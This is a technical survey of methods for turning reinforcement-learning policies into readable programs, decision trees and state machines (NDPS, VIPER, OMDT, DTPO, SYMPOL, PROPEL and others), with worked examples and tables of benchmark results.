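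None of these programs closely matches the network it was fitted to. The programs steer more smoothly, with a standard deviation in steering of 0.13 on CG-Speedway-1 and 0.25 on Aalborg, against 0.60 and 0.90 for the network. Verma and colleagues also proved bounds on the programs' outputs, and found that the programs drove further than the networks with blocked sensors and on new tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs manage new tracks only because they drive more slowly.

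### Acrobot, CartPole and MountainCar

The appendix to the PIRL paper covers three standard control problems, cart-pole, Acrobot and MountainCar, in which the agent chooses between two or three actions. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-link arm with a motor only at the middle joint. In MountainCar, it rocks an underpowered car back and forth to get it out of a valley. In both of these, the agent loses one point per step for up to 200 steps, so a score of −84 means about 84 steps.

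With so few actions, Verma and colleagues could also fit the program's numbers with an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Each recorded state adds one constraint, which requires the program's action to match the network's to within a fixed error. Because the network is also imperfect, the solver maximizes the total weight of the constraints it satisfies instead of having to satisfy them all.

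| | Acrobot | CartPole | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as solved at | no threshold | 195 | −110 |
| Neural network | −63.17 | 197.53 | −84.73 |
| NDPS with an SMT solver | −84.16 | 183.15 | −108.06 |
| NDPS with Bayesian optimization | −127.21 | 143.21 | −143.86 |
| Lowest possible score | −200 | 8 | −200 |

Only one program passes a threshold, and it does so narrowly. Bayesian optimization did worse on all three problems. Verma and colleagues explain that when the actions vary so little, it needs a larger record and gets stuck more easily in local minima. They didn't use the solver for racing because it handles continuous actions poorly.

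The resulting programs are tiny. The one for Acrobot compares a single reading, out of six, with a constant. The one for MountainCar reads:

```
if (0.2498 - peek(h0, -1) > 0) and (0.0035 - peek(h1, -1) < 0)
then 0
else 2
```

Here h0 is the car's position, h1 is its velocity, action 0 pushes left and action 2 pushes right. As printed, the program pushes left when the car is rolling right at more than 0.0035, which would slow it down and leave it in the valley. Reversing the second inequality makes the program push the car roughly the way it is already rolling, which builds momentum, so the printed sign is probably a mistake.

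### How the method goes wrong

Verma and colleagues report that NDPS is quite sensitive to the program it starts from. This is unsurprising, since step 5 considers only programs similar to the current one and step 6 ends the search the first time the return fails to improve. TORCS is also not deterministic even with a fixed random seed, as Verma notes, so one unlucky lap could end a search that was going well. As a result, repeated searches on the same track return different programs with different lap times. The 2018 results don't show this variation because they give one figure per track and no spread.

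Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, ran NDPS again with 25 random seeds on each of five tracks. Lap times here are medians of each run's best lap, in seconds:

| Track | Network | NDPS | Runs that crashed (same for both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.82 | 108.25 | 24% |
| E-Road | 89.71 | 126.80 | 28% |
| Aalborg | 101.06 | 163.25 | 40% |
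| Ruudskogen | no median lap | no median lap | 68% |
| Alpine-2 | no median lap | no median lap | 92% |

The programs were 37% to 62% slower than the networks, so the 13% on CG-Speedway-1 looks like a favourable case. Crash rates were identical for networks and programs on every track, which suggests that a program fitted to a network that can't finish a track can't finish it either. These failures come from the teacher network, since a simple handwritten PID controller finished all five tracks in every run. That controller was very slow, though, taking 244 seconds on Aalborg, so fitting a program's numbers to a competent teacher is still very useful.

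A teacher network can perform well and still follow a policy that no program in the language can match. Suppose the network steers hard left in one situation and hard right in another, and the program cannot tell the two apart. Every steering angle in between then gives the same total distance, including straight ahead, which may be the worst choice in both situations. The distance stays large no matter how long the search adjusts the program's numerical parameters, and the program earns much less reward than the network. In the 2019 paper, Verma and colleagues call this loss a distillation gap, and they designed their method, PROPEL, to close it by improving the network and the program in turn.

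The other weakness is that someone has to write a new sketch for each kind of task. The published programs for the three control problems, for example, contain no PID controllers. According to the survey of earlier work in *Can You Improve My Code?* (2023), a later system called Sketch-SA learns the sketch by imitation and then completes it by trying out programs in the environment. Two other systems, π-PRL and Bi-S, don't use a teacher.

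### Local search with types instead of a sketch

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) still uses a teacher but no sketch. Its programs are expressions in a typed lambda calculus, a notation in which every program consists of functions applied to arguments and every expression has a type. For example, `gt` (greater than) takes two numbers and returns a truth value, while `if` takes a truth value and two expressions that share a type. The search fills each blank only with expressions of the right type, so it never tries adding a number to a truth value. This rules out many programs without anyone having to guess the policy's structure.

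In each round, the method visits every position in the program's syntax tree and tries replacing the expression there with every well-typed expression up to four levels deep. The replacement can use the removed expression as a single building block, so a round can also wrap existing code in a larger expression. For instance, it could turn `8*x1` into `if x1 > 0.6 then 8*x1 else x3`. The method keeps the program that most closely imitates the teacher and runs it in the environment. The teacher labels the states it reaches, and the next round starts from that program. The search produces numbers by combining a few constants in the language, such as 0.5 and 8, through arithmetic, so there is no separate step for fitting them.

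Small edits let the program grow without an enormous search. In the paper's tests, a single search to five levels evaluated about as many programs as twenty rounds of searching to four levels. On 100 randomly generated target programs, with ten input-output examples for each, the method matched all ten examples for many of the targets, improved steadily on most of the others, and made no progress on a few.

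The main experiment has a pendulum that the policy must swing up and balance. The teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons, trained for 5 million steps. After four rounds, the method found a program that could do the task. In ordinary notation, with x1 and x2 for the sine and cosine of the angle and x3 for the angular velocity, the torque is:

```
x1 * cos(exp(sign(x3 + exp(x2)^2 - 1)))
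```

The paper calls this simple and interpretable, but it takes some working out. Since `sign` returns −1 or 1 except exactly on the boundary, the cosine can only come to about 0.93 or −0.91, and the program is really an if-statement:

```
if x3 + exp(2*x2) > 1 then -0.91*x1 else 0.93*x1
```

(The language listed for the experiment has neither `cos` nor `exp`, so the search must have used functions the paper doesn't list.) By round 56, the program had grown to 121 tokens. It resembled the network more closely, but it was much harder to read and the gain was only minor.

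## Extracting a decision tree from a trained network

NDPS and the local search both have to find the program's structure. Decision trees avoid most of that work because each test in an ordinary tree compares one input with a constant, and a fast standard algorithm can build the whole tree from a table of labelled examples. In VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction), Bastani and colleagues use this algorithm as the fitting step of DAgger. They also change which states the tree is trained on, giving more weight to those where a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

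### The VIPER algorithm

1. Let the teacher play some episodes, and record each state with the action that the teacher took.
2. Give every recorded state a weight, which is the most reward that a wrong action there could cost.
3. Draw a training set from the record at random, picking states in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a tree to the training set.
5. Let the new tree play, label the states it reaches with the teacher's actions, add them to the record and go back to step 2.
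6. After a set number of rounds, test the trees from all the rounds and keep the best.

For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds and recorded ten episodes in each.

The weight comes from the teacher's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the return the teacher expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its own policy afterwards. V(s) is the return it expects if it follows its own policy from the start. The weight is

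w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum over all actions a.

Suppose a state has two actions worth 10 and 9.9. Choosing the wrong one loses very little reward, so the state's weight is only 0.1. In another state the actions are worth 10 and 0, so the weight is 10 and VIPER samples that state a hundred times as often. The weight is always based on the worst action, though, so a state with actions worth 10, 9.9 and 0 also gets a weight of 10, even if the tree is likely to confuse only the first two.

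Teachers trained by policy gradients have no Q-function, so Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to each action. If V(s) is the value of the most likely action, a state where the teacher gives two actions probabilities of 99% and 1% has a weight of 4.6, and one where it gives them 60% and 40% has a weight of 0.4. This weight measures the teacher's confidence, which can be high even when the choice hardly affects the return. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead uses the gap between the network's two highest action scores before it converts them to probabilities. With two actions, this gap equals Bastani and colleagues' weight. With more, it compares the most likely action with the second most likely, rather than with the least likely.

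The algorithm in step 4 is CART (classification and regression trees), which dates from 1984. It builds the tree from the top down, trying every input and threshold and keeping the test that best separates the actions. Suppose a cart-pole training set has five states labelled Left and five labelled Right. Two states drawn at random, with replacement, have different labels with probability 0.5. A test on the pole's angle puts four Lefts and one Right on one side and the reverse on the other, which lowers this probability to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 on each side. A test on the cart's position splits them three to two and two to three, which only lowers it to 0.48. CART therefore chooses the angle and repeats the process on each side, never revising an earlier test, until a group contains only one action or the tree reaches its size limit.

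VIPER's resampling changes the tree without changing CART. Suppose a leaf contains four states labeled Left and one labeled Right, and pushing left in the Right state drops the pole. VIPER might draw that state a hundred times, and the leaf would then choose Right. This gets the four Left states wrong, but those errors are harmless.

### Agreement with the teacher and return

Bastani and colleagues construct a small decision process to show that one policy can agree with the teacher more often than another and still receive less reward. The agent starts in the middle of a row of squares. One version has squares numbered −9 to 9 and a time limit of 30 steps. Square 9, at the right-hand end, gives a reward slightly below 30, say 29.5. A hidden square directly below square −8 gives a reward of 30, and the left-hand end gives none. The episode ends after the agent reaches an end square or the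 hidden one, or tries a move that isn't available.

The teacher walks left to square −8, steps down and collects 30. Suppose the student has only two possible policies, always going left or always going right. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher on nine of its ten decisions, but it walks past square −8 and earns nothing. A student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher on nine of its ten decisions but earns 29.5. Plain DAgger counts disagreements, so it selects the student that always goes left.

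The Q-function gives a better measure. The loss for one decision is V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the action the student takes. The losses over the student's episode add up to exactly the difference between its return and the teacher's. The student that goes right loses nothing on squares 0 to 7, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the hidden square in time. It loses 0.5 when it steps from square 8 to square 9. The student that goes left loses all 30 at square −8.

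But VIPER has to weight a state before it knows which action the tree will take there, so it uses the loss from the worst action. In this process the worst action loses 30 on every square except the two ends, because trying to step down anywhere but at square −8 ends the episode with nothing. The weights are therefore equal, and VIPER would prefer the student that goes left, just as DAgger does. So the example supports using the exact loss, but VIPER uses only an upper bound on it.

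The paper's performance guarantee is for Q-DAgger, a version of the algorithm for policies that are easier to fit than trees. With high probability, one of the policies it produces satisfies

return of the student ≥ return of the teacher − Tε − a small term,

where T is the length of the episode and ε is the average weighted loss of the best available policy on all the states collected. DAgger's bound multiplied the error rate by u, the most that a single mistake could cost in any state. Here each mistake counts at the weight of its own state, so the shortfall grows only in proportion to T if the student is accurate where mistakes are expensive.

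As with DAgger, the proof assumes a convex loss. Fitting a decision tree doesn't meet that assumption, so VIPER is only a heuristic. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds that grows with (T × the largest weight)². For cart-pole with T = 200 steps and weights of up to 200 points, that is about 1.6 billion rounds, ignoring constant factors.

### Tree sizes and returns

The node counts below include both tests and leaves.

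| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong, from symbolic inputs | 21.0 | 21.0 | 769 |
| Toy Pong, with a wall for an opponent | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole, moving to the right | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The first three trees achieve the maximum return. In Atari Pong, the teacher network's input is the screen image, while the tree's input is seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. The cart-pole tree has a single test that chooses between two actions. Half-cheetah is a simulated running robot with continuous actions, so the leaves of its tree hold numbers. That tree takes nearly ten thousand nodes to reach 96% of the network's return. Bastani and colleagues also proved properties of the trees for the other tasks.

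On Pong, plain DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes for a perfect score of 21. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. VIPER's tree had to be six times as large to score 21. For an average score of 0, at which the agent wins as many points as it loses, DAgger needed 127 nodes and VIPER needed 31.

Later work finds much less benefit from the weights. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compared VIPER with DAgger on trees small enough to read. With at most five tests on any path, VIPER scored 457 on the 500-step cart-pole and DAgger scored 446. On Acrobot, VIPER scored −77 and DAgger −97. With eight tests, these differences almost disappeared, and VIPER did slightly worse on a lunar-landing task. Marton and colleagues note that Kohler and colleagues, who developed the tree-extraction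 method INTERPRETER, came to the same conclusion. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because the games and tree sizes differ. Pong may suit the weights especially well, since the ball is far from the paddle for much of a rally and a wrong move is easy to correct.

The perfect score on cart-pole has also not carried over to the longer version of the task. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, report an average of 367 for VIPER with trees of up to 16 leaves. Their teacher averaged 306, so the tree is unlikely to be the only cause of the low score.

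### Trees for several agents

When several agents act at once, a good action for one often depends on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents two extensions of VIPER for this case. The simpler one, IVIPER, fits a tree for each agent separately while the teacher networks control all the others. It works if only one agent needs a readable policy, but it doesn't train the trees to coordinate with each other.

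MAVIPER trains the trees of a team together:

- The trees play together when they collect new states.
- The weight of a state is averaged over what the agents outside the team might do, or over all the other agents if everyone cooperates.
- The trees grow in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a level, MAVIPER predicts what each teammate's finished tree would do in every training state, and discards the states where too few of them would act correctly.

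The method discards states in which an agent's teammates choose wrong actions, because the agent's own correct action is often worthless there and a small tree shouldn't use tests to get it right.

In one of the test games, two defenders guard two targets against an adversary that doesn't know which target is real. The defenders succeed only if they cover both. With trees at most four tests deep, and averaged over a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of episodes and MAVIPER's in about 77%. The trees' use of target positions may explain the difference. Each MAVIPER defender mostly used the position of a different target, whereas both IVIPER defenders mostly used the position of the real one, which also helps the adversary guess which it is. When Milani and colleagues removed either the predictions or the new weights from MAVIPER, the defenders did worse.

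When a MAVIPER tree up to six tests deep replaced a single network, the team kept more than 75% of its performance in all three games tried. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) still lists IVIPER and MAVIPER as the only VIPER-based algorithms for multiple agents.

### How far VIPER is from the best tree

A poor result from VIPER could mean that every tree of that size is poor, or that VIPER missed a better one. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) distinguishes between these explanations by computing the best tree directly. Its method, OMDT, needs a complete description of the environment, including every transition probability. OMDT turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Continuous variables represent how often the agent takes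 each action in each state, and constraints keep these frequencies consistent with the transition probabilities. Variables that can only be 0 or 1 choose each test and the action at each leaf, and other constraints forbid actions the tree doesn't choose. A solver then maximizes the return, and if it finishes, it proves that no tree of that size does better.

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 problems, using trees with at most seven tests and eight leaves. They gave VIPER a perfect teacher, so any shortfall comes from the extraction. In this selection of results, 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 that of an optimal policy of any size:

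| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT, two hours | Proved optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

OMDT matched or beat VIPER on 11 of the 13 problems and proved its tree optimal on seven. Where the solver ran out of time, VIPER may fall further short than the table shows. On eight problems, OMDT's small tree came close to the best policy of any size. An exact copy of the optimal policy is usually far larger. On a three-dimensional navigation task, dtcontrol, a tool that copies a policy exactly, needed 68 tests, while OMDT did equally well with seven.

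VIPER fails on XOR and on the frozen lake for different reasons. In XOR, the right action depends on whether two inputs are on the same side of their thresholds. Either test alone leaves the actions as mixed as before, so CART's greedy criterion doesn't favor the correct first test. A larger tree can overcome this weakness. In the 2024 experiments, VIPER scored 997 out of 1,000 on XOR when allowed up to 16 leaves.

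On the frozen lake, the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole, and an action can send it in any direction except backwards. The optimal teacher often passes through the right-hand side of the 12 × 12 map, and VIPER uses some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. But the small tree never reaches that side because it falls into holes on the left, which it has too few leaves to avoid. The record keeps the teacher's own episodes from the first round, which is presumably why the states on the right keep influencing the tree. OMDT uses its leaves on a simpler route. A larger tree again helps. With 16 leaves, VIPER reached the goal in 62% of runs on this map, against 64% for its teacher.

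OMDT becomes slow as problems grow. It took two seconds on the smallest lake and about 42 minutes on a stock-ordering problem with 101 states and 100 actions. In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) speed up the search by alternating between computing how good each state is under the current tree and finding the best tree for those values. With the values fixed, the states no longer depend on one another, so the solver only has to branch on the variables that define the tree, and several processors can share the work. Xiong and colleagues report that this is about ten times faster than existing approaches. However, the proof of optimality applies to each step rather than to the final tree.

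### Training trees directly by reward

When the environment's probabilities are unknown, a tree can still be trained from reward without a teacher. Topin and colleagues changed the task so that the agent can test whether an input is above some threshold before it acts. These tests and actions form a tree. According to *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, this method significantly outperforms VIPER, especially for small trees. Marton and colleagues object that the altered task is harder to learn, which limits the method to very simple problems.

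DTPO, the method in Vos and Verwer's 2024 paper, replaces PPO's policy network with a tree whose leaves hold action probabilities. In each round, the tree acts for 10,000 steps. A separate network, which the final policy doesn't use, helps estimate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. DTPO then uses the gradient to set new target probabilities for every state the tree visited. For example, the target for Left might rise from 0.5 to 0.6 in a state where Left worked well. DTPO fits a new tree to these targets with CART and keeps it if it improves the objective. The tree doesn't need to be differentiable, because the gradient is only used to compute how its predictions should change. After the last round, each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

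Vos and Verwer tested DTPO and VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves and similar amounts of experience. VIPER's teacher was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns Q(s, a) and picks the action with the highest value. The results are averages over three runs:

| Task | DQN | VIPER | PPO network | DTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 500 steps | 306 | 367 | 493 | 494 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −154 | −207 | −149 | −628 |
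| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Navigation in three dimensions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 53.2 | 49.3 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Neither VIPER nor DTPO is better overall. VIPER does badly wherever its teacher does, and DTPO tends to succeed where PPO does. But on the pendulum, the PPO network does well and DTPO doesn't, so the choice of learning method doesn't fully explain the results.

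Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, adjusts one tree gradually instead of building a new one each round. When the tree chooses an action, it rounds the smooth function σ to 0 or 1, so every test is a yes-or-no test on a single input. When SYMPOL computes the gradient, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of σ. The gradient is therefore approximate, but the tree that collects rewards during training needs no conversion afterward, so no performance is lost in extracting it. By contrast, a soft tree, which follows all its branches at once with different probabilities, scored 500 on cart-pole but 128 after the researchers converted it to an ordinary tree.

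The next table compares SYMPOL with trees that were copied from a network and could have up to eight tests on a path. Marton and colleagues didn't apply VIPER to the tasks with continuous actions.

| Task | DAgger | VIPER | SYMPOL | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 500 steps | 476 | 480 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −75 | −75 | −80 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −150 | −169 | −57 | 241 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 96 | – | 94 | 95 |
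| Pendulum, continuous | −854 | – | −323 | −191 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes after pruning, and the DAgger trees about 292. SYMPOL performed much better on the pendulum and the lunar lander, but every tree performed far worse than the network on the lander.

Training a tree this way is easily disrupted, because changing the top test can send most states down a different path. SYMPOL therefore increases both the batch size and the amount of experience it collects between updates as training proceeds. With a fixed batch size, its score on the lunar lander fell from −57 to −321. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on SYMPOL, stresses that it also works with a second policy-gradient method, A2C. With A2C, SYMPOL scored 58 on the continuous MountainCar, while the network scored 0 and so had no useful policy for a tree to copy.

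### When to choose a tree

A tree suits an agent with a small set of discrete actions. Each leaf normally holds one fixed action, so a tree can only approximate a smoothly varying force in steps, and it needs many leaves to make the steps small. The half-cheetah tree is an extreme case of this.

The inputs should also be few and meaningful. A test on the ball's position makes sense to a reader, but a test on one pixel usually doesn't. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects VIPER for high-dimensional and continuous control on the grounds that it doesn't scale. Even with good inputs, a tree that tests them one at a time struggles when the right action depends on a weighted sum, as in DiPRL's cart-pole program, because it has to approximate a sloping boundary with a series of single-input tests. An oblique tree can test the sum directly,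 but each test is harder to read. Marton and colleagues print a soft tree for cart-pole whose first test combines all four inputs, while SYMPOL's tree for the same task first tests whether a single velocity is at most −0.8.

Tasks that need loops or memory require a program other than a decision tree, unless the designer can supply the missing memory as an input, such as the robot's last action in Karel's staircase task.

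If a tree does suit the task, the choice of method depends mostly on what is available. OMDT or SPOT can find excellent small trees when the environment is fully known and has at most a few thousand states. VIPER is convenient when a good Q-learning teacher already exists and the tree can be fairly large. DTPO and SYMPOL are worth trying first when the teacher is poor or the tree's size is strictly limited.

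## Training when the program cannot express what the network does

Ordinary training pushes a teacher network towards the behavior that earns the most reward, even if no short program can reproduce it. The representation gap is the difference between the teacher's behavior and the closest behavior the programming language can express. Searching longer for a program cannot close this gap, so researchers can instead change the teacher, or train the program directly on reward without a teacher.

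### A teacher that steers too finely

Suppose a car's position relative to the centre line, x, runs from −1 to 1, and the teacher steers by −x. The student is a decision tree with three leaves, so it can output only three steering angles. If all positions are equally common, the tree closest to the teacher divides the road into three equal strips and steers by 2/3, 0 and −2/3. Its average error is 1/6. With k leaves, the average error is 1/(2k), so reducing it to 0.01 would take 50 leaves.

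Whether this error matters depends on the road. In the middle strip the tree steers straight ahead, so the car drifts until it enters an outer strip and then turns sharply. On a wide road, this weaving only slows the car a little. But if the teacher takes a shortcut between two posts that requires fine steering, the tree copies the teacher and the car hits a post. Three angles might be enough for a longer route over open ground, but the tree never learns that route, because the teacher labels every state with the action that leads to the shortcut.

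The tree therefore loses reward for two reasons. The longer route takes more time than the shortcut, and no training method can avoid that loss without a richer language. The rest of the loss, the difference in reward between taking the longer route and crashing, comes from copying this particular teacher, and a better training method can recover it.

### PROPEL: improving the network and the program in turn

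Verma and colleagues based PROPEL on mirror descent, a method for minimizing a quantity when only some candidates are acceptable. Each round takes a gradient step as if all candidates were acceptable, then moves to the acceptable candidate nearest to where the step ended. The method works with several definitions of "nearest". With squared distance, which they mostly use, it is gradient descent with this correction after every step.

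In PROPEL the acceptable candidates are programs. The larger space consists of mixed policies,

h(s) = π(s) + λf(s),

where π is a program, f is a neural network and λ is a small number. The network adds a correction to the program's action. Since the network has ordinary weights, policy gradients can train it even if the program has no usable gradient. The loop is:

1. Start with a program, either a handwritten one or one that imitates a trained network.
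2. Update: hold the program fixed, start a network f with random weights, and train f by policy gradient so that π + λf earns more.
3. Project: use the mixed policy as a teacher and fit a new program to it with DAgger.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new program. After a set number of rounds, output the latest program.

Suppose the language only allows steering in proportion to x, and the current program steers by −0.5x. The network learns to add −0.1 at x = 0.5 and −0.3 at x = 1, so the mixed policy steers by −0.35 and −0.80 at these points. No program in the language matches both values, but −0.78x comes closest in squared distance and becomes the next program. It steers more strongly than the old program, which is the change that earned more reward.

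NDPS and VIPER correspond to a single projection from a fixed network. PROPEL's teacher starts each round from the program's current behavior, so the program has less to copy. Keeping the teacher close to the program also makes the gradient estimates less noisy but adds some bias. PROPEL can reduce simulation by keeping the states from earlier rounds and relabeling them with the new teacher.

#### The guarantee

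Write J(π) for the expected total cost of a policy, so that lower is better, and π* for the best program in the language. After T rounds, the expected average cost of the programs exceeds J(π*) by

O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β),

where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β their bias, and ε the error of the projection. If σ is 1, β is 0, ε is 0.01 and we ignore constant factors, the bound is 0.14 after 100 rounds and never falls below 0.10. Imperfect imitation therefore adds a fixed amount, and its errors don't build up from round to round. The bound applies to the average over all rounds, though, while PROPEL outputs the last program. It also compares the programs with the best program, so it doesn't limit how far they fall short of the network.

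The proof assumes that J is convex, so a policy that averages the actions of two others has a cost no higher than the average of their costs. Driving easily violates this assumption. A car can avoid an obstacle by steering left or right, but averaging the two angles steers it straight into the obstacle. Verma and colleagues also note that σ can grow exponentially with episode length in the worst case. The theorem is a good reason to try the loop, but it doesn't guarantee good lap times.

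#### Racing results

For the racing experiments, PROPEL started from the slow handwritten PID controller that finished all five tracks, and used DDPG in step 2. (PPO and TRPO, another policy-gradient method, never learned to complete these tracks.) The table gives the median of each run's best lap, in seconds, over 25 runs, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets:

| Track | NDPS program | PROPEL program | VIPER tree | PROPEL tree |
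|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 108.25 (24%) | 93.67 (4%) | 83.60 (24%) | 78.33 (4%) |
| E-Road | 126.80 (28%) | 119.17 (4%) | 87.53 (28%) | 79.39 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 163.25 (40%) | 147.28 (12%) | 110.57 (40%) | 109.83 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | none (68%) | 124.58 (16%) | none (68%) | 118.80 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | none (92%) | 256.59 (16%) | none (92%) | 236.01 (36%) |

PROPEL's programs were faster than NDPS's on all three tracks where both have a median lap. They closed about half of the gap between NDPS and the DDPG network on G-Track, a quarter on Aalborg and a fifth on E-Road. PROPEL's trees were faster than its programs on every track, and beat the network on G-Track and E-Road. Since the trees and programs were trained with the same method, this suggests that the PID language now limits the programs more than the training does.

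PROPEL's lower crash rates are harder to attribute to the loop, because PROPEL started from a controller that never crashed, while NDPS and VIPER imitated DDPG networks trained from scratch. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from DDPG networks, its policies also failed on several tracks.

PROPEL found an acceleration program with the same form as the NDPS program for Aalborg. It switches between two target engine speeds, 0.45 near the centre line and 0.39 elsewhere. The central strip is eleven times as wide as in the NDPS program but still covers only about 1% of the sensor's range.

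### A teacher that stays close to the student

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, shape the teacher more directly, by rewarding it for behavior that the student can reproduce. Their student is a state machine, whose modes, actions and transitions take these forms:

- **Actions.** The action in each mode is either a constant or a simple formula such as α₀(o[i] − α₁), where o[i] is one reading and the α's are numbers to learn.
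- **Transitions.** Each pair of modes has a condition for switching from one to the other, such as o[i] ≤ α, or several such comparisons with "and" or "or" between them. If more than one condition holds, the machine follows the one that holds by the largest margin.

These machines are hard to train on reward alone. As a baseline, Inala and colleagues optimized all the numbers in a machine together for up to two hours on ten threads. The machines did badly even in their training conditions because the optimizer kept getting stuck in local optima.

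#### How teacher and student adapt to each other

The teacher here is a procedure, rather than a network, that computes a plan for each starting position. A plan is a fixed list of actions with a duration for each. Because it has no conditions or loops, gradient-based optimization works well on it, provided there is a model of how the system moves. But each plan works only for the starting position it was computed for.

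From a starting position x₀, the teacher looks for the plan τ that maximizes

λR(τ) + log p(τ | π, x₀),

where R(τ) is the reward and p is the probability that the current student π would produce the same plan. The reward is 0 for a safe run that reaches the goal and negative otherwise. Inala and colleagues set λ to 100. If the student is ten times as likely to produce one plan as another, the first plan gains log 10, or about 2.3, which is worth only 0.023 of reward. Similarity to the student therefore mostly decides between plans that work about equally well. (They can't compute p exactly, so they draw plans from the student, keep the ten best, and penalize the teacher for moving away from them.)

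The student then has to merge the plans into one machine and work out which mode each step of a plan belongs to. Ten plans of ten steps each, with four modes, give 4¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. Inala and colleagues avoid trying them all by using expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating how likely each step is to belong to each mode and refitting the machine using those probabilities. A mode's action becomes a weighted average of the actions in its steps. The transitions are small decision trees, and the fit favors trees that trigger when a step ends and not before.

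Inala and colleagues show two rounds of this from two starting positions. The teacher's first plans both scored a perfect 0, but the machine that imitated them scored −0.30 and −0.36. In the second round, with the same language, the teacher found plans that also scored 0 but were closer to what the machine could do, and the machine's scores improved to −0.15 and −0.04.

#### The parking machine, mode by mode

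Inala and colleagues' original version of the car-parking machine gets a car out from between two parked cars and into the lane on its left. It has three working modes:

| Mode | Velocity | Steering angle | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 2.4 | 0.35 (left) | to m₂ if the gap in front is 0.31 or less; to m₃ if x ≤ −1.13 |
| m₂ | −2.0 | −0.09 (right) | to m₁ if the gap behind is 0.33 or less |
| m₃ | 1.6 | −0.35 (right) | to the end if the heading is 1.58 or less |

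The machine enters m₁ immediately and then alternates between m₁ and m₂ until the car clears the one in front. Reversing with the wheels turned right swings the nose to the left, as does driving forward to the left, so both modes rotate the car the same way. Mode m₁ rotates it about five times as fast. When the car's sideways position x reaches −1.13, the car is far enough out, and m₃ turns it back to the right. The lane's direction is π/2, or 1.571 radians, so m₃ ends when the car is almost exactly parallel to the lane.

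The machine doesn't count these maneuvers, so the car switches between m₁ and m₂ more often in a tighter space. Inala and colleagues trained the machine with 12 to 13.5 meters between the parked cars and tested it with 11 to 12 meters.

#### Results

Inala and colleagues ran the same kind of test on six control problems, including a heavier pendulum and a longer obstacle course for a quadcopter. On four of the six, every test run was safe and reached the goal. On the other two, both quadcopter courses, some runs ended in a collision late in the course. PPO networks mostly did well in training and badly in the tests, though on the pendulum and a swimming robot they also succeeded in the tests but took longer. Later researchers re-tested the comparison with PPO on the parking task. Inala and colleagues also tried networks with their own memory (LSTMs), which often performed poorly even in training.

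The main experiments and two further problems took 2 to 13 rounds of teaching, and no machine had more than four modes. Inala and colleagues say they don't aim at problems that need large machines, because the number of possible transition structures grows exponentially with the number of modes. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023) criticize the approach for this limit in *Program Machine Policy*, arguing that it struggles to scale to diverse and complex behaviors.

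### Training the structure and the numbers together

In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, Qiu and Zhu (2022) train a program without a teacher. Their method, π-PRL, uses policy gradients to search for the program directly. This requires the program to be differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly with every number in it.

If-statements are the first obstacle. π-PRL replaces `if B then C else E` with

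σ(B)·C + (1 − σ(B))·E,

where B is a weighted sum of the inputs and σ is the smooth function from 0 to 1 introduced earlier. Suppose C steers by 1 and E by −1. If B is 0.4, an ordinary if-statement returns 1, but the smooth one returns 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If B is 4, the smooth one returns 0.96. The two versions therefore differ most where the decision is close.

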